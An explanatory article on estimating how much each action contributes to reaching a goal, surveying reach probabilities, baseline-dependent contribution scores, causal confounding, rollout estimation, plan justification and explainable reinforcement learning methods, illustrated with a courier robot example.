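# Estimating how much each action contributes to reaching a goal state

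## What it means for an action to contribute to a goal

A delivery robot, a chess program and a doctor treating a chronic illness all make a long sequence of choices before anyone can tell whether they have succeeded. An action's contribution is how much it raised or lowered the chance of success. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error, call the task of estimating this contribution the credit assignment problem. The name goes back to Marvin Minsky, who in 1961 described the difficulty of dividing credit for a success among the many decisions behind it.

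Learning algorithms need to estimate how much each action contributed to an outcome because they reinforce the choices that earn credit, and people need such estimates to check or understand an agent. In *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, Baier, Keane and colleagues note that common explanation methods can reveal which features of a situation led an agent to pick an action, but not how that action served the agent's long-term objective. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières (2026) reviewed more than 250 papers and sorted them by whether they explain an agent's overall behavior, one sequence of events, or one choice. Measuring contribution relates a single choice to the outcome of the whole sequence.

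Researchers have not settled on a measure of how much an action contributes to a goal. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret et al., 2023) compared ten measures and found broad agreement on the informal idea of credit but not on the mathematics. Most of the ten still use the same few ingredients.

### States, actions and the chance of arriving

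The standard model is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a state s, which describes its situation, and takes an action a. The transition function p(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of each possible next state s′. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The agent chooses actions according to its policy π(a | s), which gives the probability of each action in each state. A run is one recorded sequence of states and actions.

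*J-P* (Batz, Kaminski and colleagues, 2024) sets out the same model for formal verification, the field that proves properties of programs and systems. Verification researchers call the policy a scheduler and let it depend on the whole history as well as the present state. Once the scheduler and starting state are fixed, every finite run has a probability equal to the product of the transition probabilities along it.

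To talk about success, we also need a goal set G, the states that count as having succeeded, and a horizon k, the number of steps ahead that we are willing to look. The reach probability ρ(s, a, k) is then the chance that the agent enters G within k steps if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards. For a policy that looks only at the present state, two rules are enough to compute it:

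- For a state: ρ(s, k) = 1 if s is in G. If s is not in G and k = 0, then ρ(s, k) = 0. Otherwise ρ(s, k) = Σₐ π(a | s) · ρ(s, a, k).
- For an action in a state outside G: ρ(s, a, k) = Σ p(s′ | s, a) · ρ(s′, k − 1), where the sum runs over the possible next states s′.

A robot courier has to carry a parcel across a river. It can take the bridge, with a reach probability of 0.9, or the ford, with a reach probability of 0.6. It can also wait, but flooding then closes both routes, so waiting has a reach probability of 0. The courier's policy takes the bridge half the time and the ford half the time, and never waits. Its chance of delivering the parcel is therefore 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.75.

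These numbers depend on what the courier does after crossing. If its policy were to turn back at the first muddy track beyond the ford, the ford's reach probability would be 0 even if the river were calm. Pignatelli and colleagues give the example of an agent picking up a key, which achieves nothing if the agent's policy never leads it to open the door. A reach probability therefore depends on both the action and the policy that follows it. Verification researchers often do not know which policy a system will follow, so they compute the highest and lowest reach probabilities over all policies, which they call schedulers.

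Pignatelli and colleagues point out that "the goal is a state" can mean that the agent should end its run there or merely pass through. Suppose that, with a horizon of 10 steps, the courier arrives at the depot on step 5, drives off on step 6 and is not there at the end. It has reached the goal only in the second sense. Saulières, Cooper and Dupin de Saint-Cyr (2023), in *Predicate-based explanation of a Reinforcement Learning agent via action importance evaluation*, check their condition only in the last state, so by their convention this courier fails. The two senses give the same result when the agent stays in the goal once it arrives.

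### Reach probability as an expected return

Reinforcement learning usually works with rewards, not goal sets. The agent receives a numerical reward at each step, and the sum of the rewards over a run is the return. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s and then following the policy. The state value V(s) is the expected return from s when the policy chooses every action, including the first.

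Reach probability is a special case of expected return. If the agent gets a reward of 1 when it first enters the goal set and 0 at every other step, every run that reaches the goal has a return of 1 and every other run has a return of 0. The expected return is then 1 × (probability of reaching the goal) + 0 × (probability of missing it), which equals the reach probability.

The agent must receive the reward only the first time it reaches a goal state. Otherwise, a courier that drove in and out of the depot three times would collect a return of 3, and an expected return above 1 cannot be a probability. Batz and colleagues redirect every transition out of a goal state to an extra "sink" state that gives no reward and has no exit, so the agent can collect the reward only once.

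*A Value Function Space Approach for Hierarchical Planning with Signal Temporal Logic* (2024) states this equivalence as a theorem for optimal policies and applies it to skills that already come with a learned value function. Someone who trains an agent on a goal reward of this kind often also gets an estimate of the agent's probabilities of reaching the goal.

Many agents, however, learn with a discount factor γ below 1, which shrinks a reward for every step of delay, so their action values are no longer plain reach probabilities. According to *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2022), these values correspond to the probability of the goal under a "discounted state occupancy", which gives later visits less weight. Discounting can reverse a ranking. If the bridge route takes eight steps longer than the ford and γ is 0.9, the bridge's 0.9 shrinks to 0.9 × 0.9⁸,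 or about 0.39, relative to the ford's 0.6. The ford then has the higher value, although the bridge is still much more likely to get the parcel across. *Parameter-Independent Strategies for pMDPs via POMDPs* (2018) notes that undiscounted rewards are sufficient when the question is whether the agent arrives at all.

### The contribution score and its comparison action

An action with a high reach probability is not necessarily important. *Skill or Luck?* (2024) opens with two people who each buy a lottery ticket. One of them wins, and picking those numbers led to the prize, but in a fair lottery any other numbers had the same chance. Pignatelli and colleagues describe a small maze-like problem in which the first move alone decides the outcome. After a good first move, every later move is optimal but makes no difference.

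An action's contribution score is its reach probability minus that of a stated alternative, called the comparison action. In the lottery, and for every move in the maze after the first, the two probabilities are equal, so the score is 0.

Subtraction also removes future rewards that don't depend on the action. *Direct Advantage Estimation* (Pan, Gürtler and colleagues, 2021) shows this with an agent that goes "up" or "down" at each step, earning an immediate reward of 1 for "up" and 0 for "down". The choice doesn't affect where the agent goes next. The action value of "up" includes all later rewards, so it changes when the agent's later behavior changes. Those rewards cancel in the difference between the values of "up" and "down", leaving the 1 that the agent gains by choosing "up".

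The choice of comparison action is obvious when there are two actions, but Pan and colleagues call it "ambiguous" when there are three or more. The courier's scores under four choices are as follows.

| Compared with | Bridge | Ford | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average of the other actions | 0.6 | 0.15 | −0.75 |
| A uniformly random action | 0.4 | 0.1 | −0.5 |
| The best alternative | 0.3 | −0.3 | −0.9 |
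| The policy's own average | 0.15 | −0.15 | −0.75 |

For the bridge, the calculations are 0.9 − (0.6 + 0)/2 = 0.6, 0.9 − (0.9 + 0.6 + 0)/3 = 0.4, 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, and 0.9 − 0.75 = 0.15. Each correctly measures a different quantity, so none is an approximation of another. The results differ only because each calculation subtracts a different baseline from 0.9.

Saulières and colleagues compare each action with the average of the others. Their scores run from −1 to 1, where 1 means that the action always leads to the desired condition and the alternatives never do, and −1 means the reverse. Comparing with a uniformly random action gives the same ranking on a smaller scale. With n actions available, the score against the average of the others is n/(n − 1) times the score against a random action, or 3/2 times for the courier's three actions. Adding a hopeless option inflates both scores. If the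 courier could also drive into the river, with a reach probability of 0, the bridge's score against the average of the others would rise from 0.6 to 0.7 with the bridge's own reach probability unchanged.

Comparing an action with the best alternative avoids this problem, because adding a bad option does not change the result. This comparison is useful for judging whether the agent could have done better, and by that standard the ford was a mistake. Reinforcement learning researchers study a similar quantity called the action gap, which is the difference in expected return between the best action and another, usually the second best.

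Subtracting the policy's own average gives what reinforcement learning calls the advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s). Pan and colleagues derive it by comparing each action with what would normally have happened, an idea from Joseph Halpern and Christopher Hitchcock's work on causation. The advantage is probably the most widely used of these scores, because it indicates which way to adjust the policy during learning. However, the advantages in any state add up to 0 when weighted by how often the policy takes each action. A courier that always takes the bridge has an average of 0.9, so its choice of the bridge scores 0.9 − 0.9 = 0. An agent with better habits therefore gets less credit for following them. This makes sense for measuring whether the agent departed from its routine, but it is misleading for measuring whether the crossing depended on the choice of route.

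An action can also be compared with a fixed default. Chockler, Sun and Kroening rank an agent's decisions by whether they add anything over a simple default action, and they conjecture that only a small share do. If the courier's default were to wait, the bridge would score 0.9. Anyone who reports a contribution score should therefore also report the comparison action, just as drug researchers report whether the control group received a placebo or the existing treatment.

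### Success after an action, and success because of it

So far we have taken the reach probabilities as given. In practice they have to be estimated, and the obvious source is a record of past runs. We can count how often the courier took the ford and how often it then delivered the parcel. But the resulting frequency can be badly wrong as a measure of how taking the ford affects delivery.

Suppose that dry and wet days are equally common, and that the ford works 80% of the time on dry days and 40% on wet days. The bridge works 90% of the time in any weather. The courier takes the ford on dry days and the bridge on wet days, but the record lists only routes and deliveries and omits the weather. In that record the ford succeeds 80% of the time, because the courier used it only on dry days. If we force the courier to take the ford every day, the ford succeeds 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 60% of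 the time. The bridge's lead over the ford is 10 percentage points in the record and 30 when we force each route.

The weather is a confounder because it influences both the action and the outcome. A courier that chose by coin toss would also use each route half the time, but the estimate for the ford from its record would be the correct 60%. Knowing how often an agent takes each action is therefore not enough to tell whether there is a confounder.

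Confounding can shrink the difference between two actions or even reverse it. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) describes a clinic where physicians choose between two treatments based on the patient's age, but the record omits age. The example leaves one number open, which we set to 0.1 here. The oldest fifth of patients then receive treatment A and none of them recover, while 37.5% of the patients on treatment B do. Treatment A looks useless only because the physicians give it to patients whom neither treatment can help. If every patient received the same treatment, 40% would recover with A and 30% with B.

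Bareinboim and colleagues place these two readings in a scheme named after the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) also describes. Association, written P(success | action), is how often success followed the action in what we observed. Intervention, written P(success | do(action)), is how often success follows if we force the action and let everything after it unfold anew. The contribution score, as used here, is a difference between the results of two interventions.

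Association and intervention agree when the recorded state includes everything that influences both the choice and the outcome. Pan and colleagues assume that the agent's environment is fully observable, with no hidden confounders, so they can interpret the advantage directly as a causal effect. Adding the weather to the courier's state also makes association and intervention agree, and it gives a more informative answer, since the bridge beats the ford by 0.1 on dry days and by 0.5 on wet ones. But this courier never took the ford on a wet day, so the 40% can't be estimated from the record, even with the weather included. Estimating it requires sending the courier across the ford on a wet day or simulating that trip.

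Pearl's scheme has one more level, the counterfactual, which concerns a run that has already happened. Suppose the courier took the bridge this morning and failed, and we want to know whether the ford would have worked. The forced success rates, 0.9 for the bridge and 0.6 for the ford, are not enough to tell. Out of 100 mornings, the bridge fails on 10 and the ford works on 60, and those 60 might include all of the bridge's bad mornings or none of them. The ford would have failed too if the same storm closed both routes, but it may have been fine if a jammed barrier closed the bridge. Answering the question requires a structural causal model, a set of equations that give each variable as a function of its causes and a noise term. With this model, one can change the action while keeping the morning's chance events the same.

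### Estimating the score with rollouts

When the transition function is known and the number of states is small, a computer can apply the two rules for reach probability directly. Most interesting problems are too large for that, so the usual substitute is simulation. In each run, called a rollout, the simulator starts in the state where the agent made its choice, forces the action in question, and then follows the policy until the agent reaches the goal or the horizon runs out. A rollout scores 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the average over n rollouts estimates the probability of reaching the goal after that action. The same procedure gives an average for the comparison action, which is subtracted from the first. Because the simulator forces the action regardless of why the agent would have chosen it, the difference estimates the effect of an intervention.

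Averages of this kind are correct in the long run but noisy, as Pan and colleagues note of sampling methods in general. For an action with reach probability ρ, an estimate from n rollouts has a standard error, or typical distance from the true value, of √(ρ(1 − ρ)/n). With 100 rollouts per action, this is 0.030 for the bridge and 0.049 for the ford. Errors in independent estimates combine as the root of the sum of their squares, so the difference of 0.3 has a standard error of √(0.030² + 0.049²), or about 0.06, and a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.19 to 0.41. This is enough to conclude that the bridge is better, but not to say precisely by how much. The standard error is proportional to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many rollouts, or 400 per action.

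Detecting small contributions takes many rollouts. If two actions both have reach probabilities near 0.5 and differ by 0.02, reducing the standard error of the difference to 0.01 takes about 5,000 rollouts for each action. Scoring a run of 50 steps with four possible actions at every step would take a million rollouts. An estimate of exactly 0 is also uncertain, because an action that fails in all 100 rollouts could still have a reach probability of up to about 3%.

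When the policy's probabilities are known, its average can be computed from the estimates for each action, without extra rollouts. For the courier, the average is half the bridge estimate plus half the ford estimate, so the bridge's advantage is half the difference between them, or 0.15, with a standard error of about 0.03. Another common shortcut is to stop each rollout after a few steps and estimate the rest with a learned value function. This reduces noise, but errors in the value function bias the score, and running more rollouts does not remove that bias.

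More rollouts will not fix a faulty simulator, and a simulator built from records can contain the confounding that forcing the action was meant to avoid. Bareinboim and colleagues give the example of a stylised warehouse where unrecorded handling errors affect both the manager's orders and the next day's stock. In the records, when the shelves are empty and the manager orders nothing, the shelves are full the next day with probability 0.1. If someone forces the same decision regardless of the errors, the probability is 0.82.

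## Which steps of a plan are needed: justified actions and causal links

If every action has exactly one outcome, a single simulated run is enough to determine what happens. Every reach probability is then 0 or 1, so an action's contribution depends only on whether the agent would have reached the goal without it. Researchers in classical planning, the branch of AI that computes action sequences for such problems, have studied this question since the early 1990s, first to shorten plans and later to explain them.

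### Preconditions, effects and causal links

In classical planning, a state is a set of facts that are true or false. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can take it, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. A plan is a sequence of actions in which each action's preconditions hold when the agent reaches it and the goal facts hold at the end.

Let's say the courier now has a bridge that never fails. It starts at the depot with an empty gripper and has to deliver a parcel to a house across the river. A planner returns these six steps:

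| Step | Preconditions | Effects | Causal link | If the courier skips only this step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pick up a crate | At depot, gripper empty | Holding crate, gripper full | "Holding crate" to step 2 | Step 2 is impossible |
| 2. Put the crate on a shelf | Holding crate | Crate on shelf, gripper empty | "Gripper empty" to step 3 | Step 3 is impossible |
| 3. Pick up the parcel | At depot, gripper empty | Holding parcel, gripper full | "Holding parcel" to step 6 | Step 6 is impossible |
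| 4. Drive to the bridge | At depot | At bridge | "At bridge" to step 5 | Step 5 is impossible |
| 5. Cross the bridge | At bridge | At house | "At house" to step 6 | Step 6 is impossible |
| 6. Hand over the parcel | At house, holding parcel | Parcel delivered, gripper empty | "Parcel delivered" to the goal | Nobody delivers the parcel |

A causal link joins two actions if the earlier one makes a fact true, the later one has that fact as a precondition, and no action in between changes it. Links can also begin at the initial state or end at the goal. A program extracts the links from a finished plan by searching backward from each precondition for the nearest action that makes it true.

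Causal links can explain why an action is in a plan. The courier crosses the bridge to get to the house, where it can hand over the parcel. Baier and colleagues describe links as a widely used way to justify an action's contribution to a plan. But a link only shows that a later step uses an action's effect, not that the plan would fail without it. For example, step 1 is linked to the goal through steps 2, 3 and 6, although the delivery has nothing to do with the crate.

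*Step-by-Step Task Plan Explanations Beyond Causal Links* (Lindner and Olz, 2022) points out that causal links also fail to distinguish making a later step possible from making it necessary. In one example, a robot serves the last coke and then refills the fridge, which has room for only one coke. Serving the coke empties the fridge, which makes refilling possible, so a link connects the two actions. An explanation built from links would therefore be that the robot served the coke in order to refill the fridge. In another example, a robot passes too close to someone and apologizes. Apologizing has no precondition, so no link connects the two actions, even though the first is the reason for the second.

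Lindner and Olz propose a counterfactual test instead. A fact makes an action necessary if, had the fact been false at that moment, some of the remaining steps would have reached the goal without that action. In the courier's plan, step 2 is necessary in this sense because step 1 leaves the gripper full, a problem that step 2 solves.

### When a step counts as justified

*A Spectrum of Plan Justifications* (Fink and Yang, 1993) defines several standards for a plan without useless steps. Under the weakest, backward justification, an action must supply a fact to the goal or to another backward-justified action. This standard credits the last action that produces a fact, even if the fact was already true. If someone pours hot water into a cup and then microwaves it, the microwaving is backward justified, although the water was already hot.

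An action is well-justified if removing it alone makes the plan invalid. Suppose the goal is a cup of hot water, and the plan is to boil cold water, pour it into the cup and microwave it. Neither the boiling nor the microwaving is well-justified, because either one is enough to heat the water. Removing both would leave a cup of cold water, so we have to remove one and then test the remaining actions again.

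The courier's plan has the opposite problem. Skipping any single step ruins the delivery, so all six steps are well-justified. Yet the courier can skip steps 1 and 2 together and still deliver the parcel with the other four. If we measure each step's contribution against doing nothing in its place, steps 1 and 2 each score 1, but the pair scores 0. These scores assume that the courier follows the remaining steps whatever happens. A courier that could replan after skipping step 1 would go straight to the parcel.

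Perfect justification rules out such groups by requiring that no set of steps, of any size, can be removed. A plan with six steps has 63 sets to consider, and a plan with 100 steps has about 10³⁰. Fink and Yang state that finding a perfectly justified version of a plan is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast in every case.

They therefore offer a greedy method, which removes one step, then removes any steps that have become impossible, and checks whether the plan still reaches the goal. If it starts with the courier's step 1, it also removes step 2, which has become impossible, and the other four steps still deliver the parcel. If it starts with step 2, the courier can't pick up the parcel, so step 6 is also removed and the delivery fails. The method therefore finds that steps 1 and 2 are useless only when it starts with step 1. It is fast when the steps have a fixed order. When a plan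 leaves some of the order open, even deciding whether one particular step can be removed is NP-complete, as Olz and Bercher (2019) proved in *Eliminating Redundant Actions in Partially Ordered Plans*.

Exact solutions are often feasible in practice. *Finding Minimal Plan Reductions Using Classical Planning* (Salerno, Fuentetaja and Seipp, 2025) turns the old plan into a new planning problem in which the agent goes through the steps in order and takes or skips each one. Skipping has zero cost, so the lowest-cost solution is the lowest-cost version of the plan with no superfluous steps, after a small adjustment for zero-cost actions. The paper's simplest formulation solved 683 of 700 plans within 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory each.

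Those plans came from five planners built for speed. The average share of redundant actions ranged from about 4% for two of the planners to 23% for another, and one planner's few plans for a data network problem averaged 57%. However, only 0.7% of actions were redundant because no useful later step used their effects. Most redundant actions therefore look useful if we only check whether a later step uses their effects.

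A plan can also have more than one version with no unnecessary steps. An example from Salerno and colleagues can be pictured with three lamps, which are all off and should all be on. The agent switches lamps 1 and 2 on together, switches both off, and then switches on lamps 1, 3 and 2 one at a time. We can drop the first two steps and keep the last three, or keep only the first step and the one for lamp 3. Switching on lamps 1 and 2 together is essential to the second version but absent from the first, so whether the agent needs that step depends on the version.

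### Policies whose actions have several outcomes

Removing a step makes sense when a plan is a list of actions but not when it is a policy, because an agent that doesn't act stays in the same state, and the policy picks the same action again. *Generalizing Action Justification and Causal Links to Policies* (Sreedharan, Muise and Kambhampati, 2023) avoids this problem by examining the runs that a policy can produce.

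One definition of a required action applies to fully observable non-deterministic planning, where the agent always knows the current state but an action may have several possible outcomes. An action is required in a state if, for every run from that state to the goal, deleting the action leaves a sequence that no longer works. When every action has a single outcome, this definition is the same as Fink and Yang's well-justification.

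In one example, a daily planner tells someone to order donuts before driving to the office. The baker may supply maple-glazed donuts, or strawberry ones with a milkshake coupon. The route to the office depends on which, and on each route a different security guard accepts a different bribe in exchange for a parking space. Ordering the donuts is required, although it seems pointless, because each outcome supplies something needed later on the corresponding route.

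To avoid checking runs one at a time, Sreedharan and colleagues build a modified planning problem with two copies of every fact. The first copy tracks the real state, so the policy chooses the same actions as before. The second tracks what the actions other than the one being tested have contributed. The tested action changes only the first copy, while all other actions change both, and their preconditions must hold in the second. An ordinary planner then looks for any combination of outcomes that reaches the goal in the second copy. If it finds one, some successful run did not depend on the tested action; otherwise, the action is required.

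A similar method finds the action's purpose. It collects the facts that every successful run must make true and that later actions or the goal depend on, then picks the earliest one that can't be achieved without the action. For the donuts, this fact is that the guard is bribed, followed by facts about the executive parking space, the executive elevator and the office. Every required action has at least one such fact, but these facts may not form a chain to the goal.

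Sreedharan and colleagues tested both methods on policies from a planner called PRP:

| Domain | Problems | Actions required, average | Seconds to test an action | Seconds to find its link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elevator | 15 | 99.8% | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| Exploding Blocksworld | 8 | 75.3% | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| Tireworld | 15 | 94.4% | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Zenotravel | 14 | 98.2% | 2.3 | 4.9 |
| Triangle Tireworld | 9 | 100% | 81.5 | 180.5 |

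The long times in the last row come mostly from four large problems, the largest with close to 400,000 facts. The percentages are harder to interpret. A high percentage doesn't rule out waste, because both of the courier's crate steps would count as required. Sreedharan and colleagues take the actions that failed the test as a sign that PRP's policies could be better, but a low percentage doesn't prove waste, since an action also fails if it is essential in most successful runs and unnecessary in one. They call their condition extremely strong and note that a policy can reach the goal without containing any required actions.

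### Achievement causes

Another approach finds causes in a finished run without removing anything. It uses the situation calculus, a logical language for describing what holds after any sequence of actions. Vitaliy Batusov and Mikhail Soutchanski introduced the concept of an achievement cause in this language in 2018. *Reasoning about Actual Causes in Nondeterministic Domains* (Khan, Lespérance and Rostamigiv, 2024) uses a later version of this concept.

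The primary cause is the action that made the goal true, provided the goal then stayed true until the end of the run. To find the indirect causes, we replace the goal with the condition that the primary cause is possible and would bring about the goal. The action that made this condition true is also a cause, and we repeat the procedure with each new cause until no earlier action qualifies.

For the courier, the primary cause is handing over the parcel (step 6). This required being at the house with the parcel, which step 5 achieved. Step 5 required being at the bridge with the parcel, which step 4 achieved after step 3 put the parcel in the gripper. Step 3 required an empty gripper, which step 2 provided, and step 1 made step 2 possible. All six steps are therefore achievement causes, including the useless pair. The procedure would exclude an action that supplies nothing required, such as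 sending a radio message on the way.

Khan and colleagues extend the definition to runs where we know what the agent did but not how each action turned out. Their robot moves to one risky place and then another, and either move may leave it vulnerable. We know only that it ended up vulnerable, which fits three combinations of outcomes. The first move "certainly causes" this result because in all three it either exposed the robot directly or made the second move possible. The second move only "possibly causes" it, since it is a cause in just one of the three.

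An action can be an achievement cause even if the goal would have been met without it. Suppose a robot must hold at least one of two objects, C and D, and picks up C and then D. Picking up C is the achievement cause, although picking up D alone would also have met the goal. *A Counterfactual Cause in Situation Calculus* (Liu and Belle, 2025) proposes a definition based on removal, in which the cause is the shortest opening part of the run that secures the goal and whose removal leaves the goal unmet. Any later steps that become impossible are removed too. In this example, the cause is both pickups.

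The achievement cause is more useful for finding out which action brought about a result, and Liu and Belle's definition is more useful for finding out what would have had to change to prevent it. However, their definition can count unexpected steps as part of the cause. If a robot breaks a fragile object by picking it up and dropping it, and then breaks a sturdier one by picking it up, cooling it and dropping it, the cause of something being broken includes picking up the second object. That step did not break anything, but removing it prevents the second breakage, which would have left something broken even if the first object had survived.

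### When the effect builds up gradually

In these examples, an action changes a fact immediately. *On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains* (Khan, Mehmood and Zilles, 2026) extends the concept of primary cause to quantities that change continuously. In that setting, the effect may appear long after the action that caused it, with unrelated actions in between.

In their example, a power plant's core starts at −50 degrees. It heats by 35 degrees per second if a pipe has ruptured, by 55 if the cooling system has failed, and by 100 if both have happened. The pipe ruptures at second 5, the cooling fails at second 15, someone measures the radiation at second 20, and someone repairs the pipe at second 26. The temperature is 300 degrees when the cooling fails and 800 at the measurement, and it passes 1,000 at second 22.

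The measurement was the last action before the temperature passed 1,000 degrees, but it had no effect on the heating. Under the definition, the primary cause is the action that brought about the conditions governing the heating when the temperature passed the threshold. Both faults were present at that point, and the cooling failure was the second to occur, so it is the primary cause. Without it, the core would have been at 685 degrees when the repair came.

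But the core would also have stayed below 1,000 degrees without the rupture. At the same rates, it would have been 555 degrees at second 26. The only reason the rupture is not the primary cause is that it came first. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that the rupture contributed, but their definition does not yet cover indirect causes.

The result of a simple removal test also depends on how long the run lasts. Suppose nobody repairs the pipe and the run continues until second 40. The rupture alone would then bring the core to 1,000 degrees at second 35, so removing the cooling failure would no longer prevent the outcome. To handle such backup causes, Khan and colleagues replace the primary cause with an action that does nothing, then do the same to each action that becomes the new primary cause, until none is left. They prove that the effect then disappears or the run becomes impossible, provided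 that nothing was driving the change from the start. They note that this doesn't show their definition is correct, because the same result would hold if we defined the cause as the last action in the run.

### How much an action helped, and compared with what

A yes-or-no verdict on whether an action is required can be a very poor guide to how much the action contributes. Suppose the courier takes a key before driving to a gate that is open on one day in a hundred. It always gets through with the key, but has only a 1% chance without it, so taking the key raises its reach probability by 0.99. Under Sreedharan and colleagues' definition, taking the key is still not required, because the courier doesn't use it on the days when the gate is open. Buying a lottery ticket is required for winning the lottery, but may raise the chance of winning by only one in ten million.

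Removing an action also compares it only with doing nothing. Crossing the bridge is justified in the courier's plan, but the ford might have worked just as well. A justified action need not be what planning researchers call an action landmark, which is an action that appears in every plan that reaches the goal. Even if we know that crossing the bridge is not a landmark, we don't know how reliable the ford is compared with the bridge. To find out, we need probabilities. Contribution scores use them, and so do definitions that count an action as a cause if it makes the goal more likely.

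## Robots and grid worlds: counting past successes or forcing random actions

The easiest way to estimate a reach probability is to use the runs an agent already produces while learning. A program can count how often the agent reached the goal after each action. With a little more effort, it can override some of the agent's choices and check whether the agent still succeeds. Researchers have used both methods to explain robots and game-playing agents, and the two can give different results for the same action.

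### A robot that reports its probability of success

In *Explainable robotic systems*, Cruz, Dazeley and colleagues (2020) wanted a robot to justify its choices to people who know nothing about machine learning. Such people can understand a 70% chance of reaching the goal more easily than an action value of −0.181.

Their main test uses a simulated humanoid robot on a floor with six rooms. The robot starts in room 0 and has to reach a table in room 5. Two routes lead there, each through two other rooms, and they are mirror images of each other. In every room the robot can take the left door, take the right door or stay. The four rooms along the routes also have an exit that leaves the floor, which ends the run in failure. The robot gets a reward of 1 for reaching the table and −1 for leaving, and it learns action values Q(s, a) from these rewards. Cruz and colleagues estimate its probability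 of success in three ways:

- **Counts from memory.** The program records every state and action. The estimate is P(s, a) = Tₛ/Tₜ, where Tₜ is the number of times the robot has taken action a in state s, and Tₛ is how many of those times belonged to a successful run.
- **A learned table.** After each step, the program updates P(s, a) ← P(s, a) + α[φ + P(s′, a′) − P(s, a)]. Here s′ and a′ are the next state and action, φ is 1 if the step completed the task and 0 otherwise, and α is the learning rate, set to 0.3.
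- **Transformed action values.** If a reward R lies n steps away and the discount factor is γ, then Q(s, a) ≈ R · γⁿ. The program treats this distance as a sign of risk and computes P(s, a) ≈ (1 − σ) · (1 + ½ log₁₀(Q(s, a)/R)), cutting the result off at 0 and 1. The parameter σ is the chance that a move goes astray.

The learned table uses a goal reward without discounting, so it tracks the probability of reaching the goal under the robot's current policy. It needs one extra number for each state and action, while the transformation needs no extra memory. For counting, the pseudocode from Cruz and colleagues clears the record at the start of each run and keeps only two running totals per state and action. This takes far less memory than their stated requirement, which grows with the number of states, actions and runs and with the length of the runs.

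Cruz and colleagues trained 20 robots for 300 runs each and concluded that the three estimates behave similarly. For the actions in room 0, the mean squared difference from the counts was between 0.005 and 0.010 for the transformed values and between 0.011 and 0.018 for the table. A value of 0.01 means a typical gap of 10 percentage points. The estimates also correlated strongly, but all three start low and rise as the robot learns, so they would correlate even if their rankings of the actions differed.

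The differences are clearer in room 1, where the left door leads off the floor and the right door leads towards the table. With 10% of moves going astray, the estimates after 300 runs were:

| Estimate | Right door | Left door |
|---|---|---|
| Counts from memory | 86.9% | 4.8% |
| Learned table | 93.8% | 14.6% |
| Transformed action values | 85.9% | 22.7% |

Taking the left door ends the run in failure at least 90% of the time, so the probability of reaching the goal after taking it is at most 10%. Only the estimates from counting stay within that limit.

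A more basic problem is that the transformation can't distinguish a distant goal from an unlikely one. Suppose a robot is certain to reach its goal, but the reward is 22 steps away and γ is 0.9. Its action value is about 0.1, which the formula turns into a 50% chance of success. At 44 steps, the formula gives 0. If an action instead reaches the goal immediately half the time and otherwise ends the run with no penalty, its value is 0.5, and the formula gives 85%. The transformation gave plausible figures in the six-room task partly because the table is only three moves from the start.

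Cruz and colleagues also applied the transformation to a robot arm that sorts six objects using camera images. Counting was impossible because the images don't form a short list of states. After 300 runs, the formula gave a 59% chance of sorting everything if the arm began by grabbing an object and 38% if it began by moving left. They did not check these figures against how often the arm finished the task, and there are reasons to doubt them. The arm earns a partial reward for each object, so its action values no longer reflect the distance to a single reward. The neural network's output layer also forces the values of the four actions to add up to 1, although completing the task earns a total reward of 3.

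*Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Introspection in a Non-episodic Task* (Ayala, Cruz and colleagues, 2021) extended the transformation to an Atari game treated as a task with no fixed end. Such a task has no final reward to divide by, so the formula uses the highest reward available in a single step. *Introspection-based Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Episodic and Non-episodic Scenarios* (2022) notes that the resulting probabilities don't settle until the action values do.

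### What the counts mix together

The two routes from room 0 are mirror images, so neither door is inherently better. Yet after 50 runs in which every move worked as intended, the counts gave 48% for the left door, 70% for the right, and 64% for staying put, which only postpones the choice. When 10% of moves did not work as intended, the left door scored higher, with 69% to the right door's 51%. Cruz and colleagues attribute the difference to the robot happening to explore one side first. By 300 runs, the gap between the doors had nearly closed.

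Part of this gap may be real. A robot that has practiced the right-hand route makes fewer mistakes there, so its current policy may be more likely to succeed after turning right. But the counts also include runs under policies the robot no longer uses.

Suppose both doors lead to success 40% of the time early in training and 90% of the time later. The robot takes the left door 40 times early and 10 times late, and the right door 10 times early and 40 times late. The left door has 16 + 9 = 25 successes out of 50, or 50%, and the right door has 4 + 36 = 40 out of 50, or 80%. These rates differ by 30 percentage points, although the doors were equally good at every stage. Training progress is a confounder here, as the weather was in the courier's record.

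The counts also give extra weight to actions the robot repeats within a run. If it stays in room 0 nine times during one successful run and once during a failed run, staying scores 9/10, even though only one of the two runs succeeded.

The learned table is less affected by old runs. With a learning rate of 0.3, each update shrinks the weight of all earlier experience by 30%, so after ten updates that experience has a weight of about 3%. However, an action the robot has stopped taking gets no updates, so its entry stays out of date. A more reliable solution is to stop training the policy and count again, forcing the robot to take each action often enough to get a useful estimate.

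### Overriding decisions and tallying the results

*Ranking Policy Decisions* (Pouget, Chockler and colleagues, 2020) forces alternatives in this way and borrows a technique from software testing called spectrum-based fault localization. A tester runs a program many times and records which lines of code it executes in each run. The tester then looks for the bug first in lines that appear often in failed runs and rarely in successful ones.

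Pouget and colleagues apply this technique to an agent's decisions instead of lines of code. The first time the agent enters a state during a run, there is a fixed probability, usually 20%, that the program overrides the agent's policy and makes it take a default action. The default is either to repeat the previous action or to take a random one. If the agent returns to that state later, the program sticks with its earlier choice of whether to override the policy. The run counts as a success if it meets a condition that the user chooses, such as reaching the destination or earning more than a certain reward, and as a failure otherwise.

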